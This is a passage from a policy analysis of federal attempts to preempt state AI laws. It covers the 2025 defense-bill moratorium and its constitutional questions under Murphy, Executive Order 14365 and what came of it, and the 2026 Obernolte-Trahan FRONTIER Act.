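Bonta and the advocacy groups argued that an override would be unwise, but they did not claim that Congress lacked the power to pass one. Congress clearly has that power for most kinds of override, because the Constitution's Commerce Clause lets it regulate trade among the states and, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explained, decide when state rules must yield to a uniform national one.

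A moratorium with no federal rules behind it is less certain to be constitutional because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). Seven justices agreed that a 1992 federal law prohibiting states from authorizing sports betting unconstitutionally placed state legislatures "under the direct control of Congress," according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018). Under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government, Congress cannot "commandeer" a state legislature by ordering it to pass a law or forbidding it to pass one.

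The sports leagues had argued that the betting law was ordinary preemption. The Court disagreed because preemption "is based on a federal law that regulates the conduct of private actors," as quoted by SCOTUSblog. Congress could itself have banned sports betting, which would have overridden state laws allowing it. The Court noted that Congress "can regulate sports gambling directly," but that each state was free to act until Congress did so, according to JD Supra.

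The House's summer moratorium resembled the betting law. It declared that no state "may enforce" a law regulating AI, and imposed no duty on any AI company. A federal standard avoids this problem. Some of the November drafts reportedly copied SB 53. Such a law would have required developers to publish their safety plans, and that requirement would have overridden any conflicting state law. The strength of the constitutional objection therefore depended on which draft the negotiators chose.

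A moratorium on state AI laws might survive in court even without a federal standard to replace them. In the essay *Moratoria After Murphy*, Riggs, a Yale law student, called such broad preemption a bad idea but argued that the Constitution allows it. Like the moratorium, the Airline Deregulation Act says that a state "may not enact or enforce" certain laws. The Supreme Court accepted that act in *Murphy* because its effect was to give airlines a right to operate free of those laws. By the same reasoning, an AI moratorium could give companies and users a right to be free of state AI laws. Riggs added that the Court had never struck down an express preemption clause for lacking a large enough federal regulatory scheme.

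Riggs also argued from the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which judges can strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed nothing on the subject. The Court once struck down an Illinois rule on truck mudflaps this way. Riggs reasoned that if courts can use the clause to remove a state rule without replacing it, Congress should be able to do the same by statute. He suggested drafting the moratorium as an immunity from civil liability, so that it would clearly give private parties a right.

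This reading is plausible, and a careful drafter could make a moratorium look much more like the airline law. But the Court described the airlines' right as subject to federal constraints, and a bare AI moratorium would add none. Epstein Becker Green's *Algorithmic Supremacy* reads *Murphy* and earlier cases as a "deepening commitment" to federalism, which would make judges less willing to extend the airline example to AI. Congress never enacted the moratorium, so no court decided the question. A well-drafted moratorium would probably have been constitutional, but it would have carried a legal risk that a federal standard would not.

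The Senate's version raised another issue because it offered states money to pause their laws. Congress may attach conditions to grants, but under a 2012 Supreme Court decision that Epstein Becker Green cited, a condition is unconstitutional if states have no real choice but to accept it. A state could have refused a share of a new $500 million much more easily than it could have risked its share of the $42.45 billion broadband program. The amount at stake, which was disputed that summer, therefore also affected how likely the measure was to survive in court.

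### The China argument

Trump made the main argument connecting the measure to defense. He wrote on November 18 that without one federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race." Thierer had likewise argued in September that the United States needed a national framework to compete with China in what some call an "AI Cold War." The full argument is that state laws raise costs and delay products, so American companies advance more slowly and China gains ground in a technology that matters to its military.

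An adviser at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told Quinlan that there was "really no argument" that the provision had anything to do with defense. That goes too far, because if state laws substantially slowed American AI, they could harm national security, and Congress would have good reason to respond. But supporters had difficulty showing that state laws had done this or soon would.

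In November 2025, the state laws had had little effect on AI development that anyone could measure. SB 53 was not due to take effect until January 2026, and Colorado's delayed law was not due to start until later that year. Utah's disclosure law was in force, but telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot is unlikely to hold back the development of advanced models. Many of the other laws that the attorneys general listed, such as those on deepfakes and spam calls, restrict particular uses of AI without limiting how companies train models. In his own post, Trump credited AI investment with helping to make the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world, and that investment had continued while states were passing these laws.

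Supporters could answer that they were trying to prevent damage, and that China might have caught up by the time a slowdown appeared in the data. Companies may also change a product before a law takes effect. Thierer drew his evidence from Europe, where he said heavy regulation had devastated the digital economy. The comparison gives some reason for caution, but Europe's technology industry differs from America's in other ways, such as its access to investment capital, so the effect of regulation is hard to isolate. The supporters' argument was a forecast about laws that had mostly not taken effect. It was a fair reason for Congress to work on a national standard, but a weaker reason to settle the matter in the last weeks of a defense bill.

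Opponents replied that rules could help the United States compete. In their November 19 letter, the advocacy groups argued that people adopt a new technology more readily when they can trust it, and that holding companies responsible for harm had ultimately helped earlier inventions such as the automobile spread. They cited no measurements of AI adoption, so this too was a forecast. Bonta pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies and had passed the country's first comprehensive privacy law. California's record shows that a state can regulate technology companies without driving the industry out, but it doesn't establish how AI companies will respond to SB 53, which the state had only just enacted.

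Opponents also made a more direct security argument. Bonta described SB 53 as a guard against "AI-induced catastrophic harms," and the advocacy groups warned that unregulated systems could help people attack critical infrastructure or produce biological weapons. Although the moratorium was defended on national security grounds, blocking SB 53 without replacing it would have weakened protection against a security threat by removing one of the few American laws aimed at such dangers.

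Thierer answered that the federal government should handle these dangers because state officials lack its technical expertise and access to classified intelligence. That is a good argument for federal rules on advanced models, but it does not support blocking state rules before federal ones exist. Even Trump had asked for "one Federal Standard."

### What the Gallup poll can show

The advocacy groups also appealed to public opinion, citing Gallup for their claim that "80 percent of Americans want to maintain rules for AI and data security." The quoted wording is the groups' own, not the text of Gallup's question.

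As reported, the Gallup finding does not show whether people want states or Congress to write the rules. Someone who wants AI rules could be satisfied by SB 53, a federal version of it, or both. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, observed that passing federal AI policy is considerably more popular than preventing states from making their own, which suggests that support for a national law does not necessarily mean support for preemption. The Gallup finding is strongest as evidence against a moratorium that would have left people with fewer AI rules than before.

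## The executive order and its results

While House leaders tried to put the AI measure into the defense bill, the White House prepared to act against the same state laws without Congress. On November 19, 2025, the day after Trump endorsed the defense bill plan, news broke of a draft executive order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy." Under the draft, the administration would sue states over their AI laws and attach conditions to federal grants. This approach would have "far less teeth than legislation," according to Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025).

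The White House then appeared to pause the draft, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed a final version on December 11, nine days after Scalise gave up on using the defense bill to override state AI laws. The timing is consistent with the White House waiting to see what Congress would do, but doesn't prove that it was.

The signed order, Executive Order 14365, kept almost all of the draft's substance and mainly changed its tone, according to Bullock's (2025) commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. The draft had criticized Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law and California's SB 53, and had dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as "purely speculative." The final text still criticized the Colorado law but left out SB 53 and catastrophic risk. Bullock thought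 this lowered the chance of federal action against SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable." The final order also added a mention of protecting children.

### What an order can do

An executive order is a set of instructions from the president to federal agencies. Congress can override state laws by passing a statute, but a president generally cannot do so by executive order, and Trump's order did not claim to. It told agencies to take steps that might lead to state AI laws being overridden later or make states reluctant to pass or enforce them. Each step depended on a court, on Congress, or on powers Congress had already given an agency. The duties and deadlines below come from the order's text in the Federal Register (2025).

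| Instrument | Deadline | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department | January 10, 2026 | A court ruling against the state law |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | No legal force of its own; other agencies use it |
| Condition on leftover broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Authority to withhold the money for this reason |
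| Conditions on other discretionary grants | None | Authority under the law governing each grant |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on an AI disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Power over AI delegated by Congress |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on deceptive AI outputs | March 11, 2026 | A court's agreement that federal law overrides the state law |
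| Recommendation for legislation | None | An act of Congress |

### The Justice Department's lawsuits

The task force's sole job was to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the administration's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. A judge cannot strike down a state law for conflicting with a president's policy, so the government's lawyers also needed legal grounds. The order listed two, that a law violated the Commerce Clause or that existing federal regulations preempted it, and allowed any other ground the Attorney General found.

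The Commerce Clause argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, which Riggs had also used to defend a moratorium. Andreessen Horowitz had made the argument in September 2025 against proposals such as New York's RAISE Act, a transparency law for advanced AI similar to SB 53. Supporters of the argument rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which concerned a requirement that growers pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona. The Supreme Court held that even a law with only incidental effects on interstate commerce is invalid if the burden is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits.

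Bullock thought this argument would probably fail against the best-known AI laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court indicated that state laws generally survive unless they deliberately favor local businesses over outside ones, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not do. Even under *Pike*, the RAISE Act has a stronger justification than Arizona's rule did, because New York's legislators were trying to protect public safety, while Arizona was only protecting its growers. To strike down the RAISE Act, a judge would have to conclude that its safety benefits were too small, a judgment courts usually leave to legislators. Bullock's objection is convincing for these two laws, but it would not save a state law that exempted the state's own AI companies. Bullock also accepted that the task force might find some law it could defeat.

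The argument that state laws conflict with existing federal regulations had a simpler problem, because few such regulations covered AI. Bullock added that a company facing heavy costs from a legally vulnerable state law could sue without the government's help, and knew of no such suit against the most prominent laws.

The Justice Department set up the task force in a memo dated January 9, 2026. By that spring, xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, had sued Colorado over the only state law that Trump's order singled out. The department intervened on April 24, which made the federal government a party to the suit. On May 14, before the court had ruled on the law, Colorado enacted a replacement for it.

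The administration disliked the law and saw it replaced, but its own contribution is hard to measure. Governor Polis had doubted the law from the start, and the legislature had postponed it once before the order was issued. Federal intervention may have made legislators hurry, or they may have acted because the law's start date was approaching. Because the law was replaced, other states did not learn whether a court would have accepted the federal argument.

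The Justice Department also filed in support of xAI in a Minnesota case. On September 4, 2026, the court denied xAI an injunction that would have blocked the state from enforcing its law. The denial did not necessarily settle whether the law was valid. Neither case had given the task force a precedent to use against other states.

### The list of "onerous" laws and the broadband money

The Commerce Department's list was supposed to guide the rest of the effort. It had to identify state laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs," and laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. The department could also name laws it thought the task force should challenge.

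A state with a law on the list could lose federal broadband money. Trump's order told the Commerce Department to make such states ineligible for BEAD non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." These funds are the BEAD broadband money that states will not need to build networks, and estimates put them at more than $21 billion. In June 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, had withdrawn its approval for states to spend BEAD money on anything except building networks.

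This threat was broader than the one in the last Senate compromise of summer 2025. A state could have avoided that earlier threat by declining the new money, but under the order it could be sure of keeping its leftover money only if it had no law that the Commerce Department considered onerous.

The order justified the condition by asserting that differing state AI laws threaten the growth of AI applications that need fast networks, and so undermine the broadband program. Bullock found this hard to take seriously, because requiring AI developers to publish safety information is unlikely to affect an internet provider's ability to build a network. The House members who signed Matsui's letter in November 2025 had objected to the draft order on similar grounds, arguing that it would punish communities by attaching "unrelated state concessions" to money Congress had already approved.

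States could argue in court that Congress set a formula for dividing the money and did not let NTIA withhold it for unrelated reasons. They could also argue that the condition was unconstitutionally coercive. They could cite a November 2025 ruling by a federal court in Rhode Island against the Department of Transportation, which had tried to make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. The judge found that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily, and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

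But the broadband law protects NTIA from lawsuits better than most grant laws protect other agencies. It exempts the agency's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for claiming that an agency acted arbitrarily. In suits brought under the broadband law itself, courts can overturn a decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to persuade a judge that their claims fell outside these limits. Bullock thought both sides had plausible arguments, and that the funding provisions had more potential to affect state legislation than any other part of the order.

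A state might also comply rather than sue, since even a successful lawsuit could delay its money for years. California and New York could afford to lose broadband money more easily than smaller conservative states with large rural populations. This made the order poorly suited to putting pressure on California, whose SB 53 the draft had attacked by name.

The threat to other grants was potentially larger but less definite. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and agencies have some discretion over more than a quarter of it. Trump told agencies to consider requiring states with disfavored AI laws to sign a binding agreement not to enforce those laws while receiving a grant. Whether an agency could legally require this would depend on what Congress had written into the law for each program.

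It is unclear whether the Commerce Department ever published its list. On March 6, 2026, five days before the deadline, the head of NTIA postponed guidance on the broadband condition, including how states could spend the $21 billion and which states might be ineligible, saying the agency needed more time to review comments (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In early September, NTIA decided to direct some of the money to homes and businesses that still lacked service but had been left out of the previous year's bidding. The agency said further guidance was not coming right away (Broadband Breakfast, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). At the end of that month, states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of their funds, and senators were pressing the agency for an answer (Keith, *Senators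 Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

Nearly ten months after Trump signed the order, states still did not know the terms for all of their remaining money. That uncertainty could have discouraged some of them from passing AI laws, but states were generally passing more. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report from June, described new state rules on chatbots used by children, AI in the workplace, and preventing catastrophes caused by AI.

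Many of the new bills were narrower than earlier ones. Levy connected this to governors rather than the order, since some had vetoed or otherwise derailed broader bills they considered too hard on the industry. Connecticut did pass a broad law in 2026. Governor Ned Lamont signed it after a trade group asked him to veto it, although Thierer had quoted him as one of the Democratic governors worried about differing state rules.

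### The FCC and the FTC

Trump asked the FCC to begin considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. If valid, the standard could have displaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act and given companies one set of disclosure rules. The FCC's deadline would run from the date the Commerce Department published its list.

A federal agency's regulation can override state law only if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. The Communications Act covers telecommunications services, and AI is not one. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said in 2025 that the agency was "taking a look" at whether the act might apply to AI anyway. Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's broad reading of an old statute. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption whose research Bullock cited, concluded that the FCC was "highly unlikely"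 to succeed.

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The order directed it to explain when that ban overrides state laws requiring changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. Under the order's reasoning, if a state forced a company to give customers false answers to avoid unequal results between groups, the state law would have to yield because federal law forbids the company to deceive them.

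The theory works only if a state law requires deception. Colorado's original law defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, and none of its requirements appeared to call for an untruthful output. Bullock added that an untrue output would not necessarily be deceptive if the company disclosed enough to keep customers from being misled. Bullock thought the Colorado law was bad but still expected states to win on this point.

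The FTC issued a proposed statement on July 1, 2026, more than three months after the deadline. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the proposal specifically mentioned the Colorado law, which the state had already repealed. The statement could still matter to other states with laws against algorithmic discrimination. But a policy statement generally cannot override a state law. It would mostly serve as an argument for companies or the Justice Department to use in court.

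### The return to Congress

The order also directed two White House officials to recommend legislation that would override conflicting state laws. It told them not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on states' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions applied only to the recommendation, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law, and the Commerce Department could still list one.

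On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for legislation that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The framework has no legal force until Congress acts on it, and any bill would face the same difficulty getting enough Senate votes as the defense bill measure had. Jung (2026), of the technology policy group TechFreedom, concluded in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved.

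Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to work with on such a bill before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had signed the November 2025 letter against the moratorium. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with groundbreaking cyber abilities, had motivated her. Her position changed less than it appears, because the letter mainly objected to Congress freezing state protections without "meaningful federal protections in place," and the signers had offered to work on federal legislation.

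In early June, Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also have put existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In a Q&A, Trahan (2026) described the plan as "federalizing" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the federal center that tests advanced AI, up from $15 million.

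Many state legislators were dissatisfied with the draft even though it contained real federal rules. On June 16, more than 200 (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Some Massachusetts lawmakers feared the plan could weaken their state's consumer and privacy protections.

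The sponsors narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of feedback, according to a press release posted by Capitol Releases. They introduced the narrower version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23 with two more members from each party, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

The bill covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the duties grow with a company's revenue and spending on AI. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo yearly independent audits and report catastrophic risks from their models. The largest would also have to let a federally licensed organization assess whether they were controlling those risks adequately. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development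 or use.

In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets and gives no expiration date for the clause. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors, rules for their own use of AI, and regulation of the businesses and people who use AI systems.

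Trahan and Obernolte's bill was therefore quite different from what Trump had asked for. It would have spared much of Colorado's original law, because that law covered businesses that use AI in decisions about consumers. It would have replaced state rules like SB 53, which Trump had removed from the list of complaints in his order, with comparable federal duties. Because those duties fall on companies, the bill also avoids most of the constitutional doubt about a bare moratorium. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had fought the defense bill measure, called the new bill an improvement on the June draft but objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

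On November 19, 2026, Trahan proposed changing the clause to floor preemption, which California's attorney general had asked for a year earlier. She released a summary but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The change could let SB 53 and the RAISE Act survive wherever they were stricter than the federal bill, but companies would still lack a uniform standard. The change would also conflict with Trump's order, which called for a framework that forbids state laws at odds with a minimally burdensome standard.

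Congress had not passed any of these proposals by the end of November. Democrats will control the House when the next Congress begins in January 2027, which strengthens Trahan's position against Republicans who want a stricter override, but her bill may not be the one that advances. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI framework instead.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced their measure as a separate bill, so other members could read its text and it had its own place in the committee process. Broadband Breakfast's account of the preemption fight in late November 2026 does not mention the fiscal 2027 defense bill. This is only weak evidence that nobody tried to use the defense bill for preemption again, because the first sign of the 2025 attempt was a remark to reporters shortly before the final text came out.
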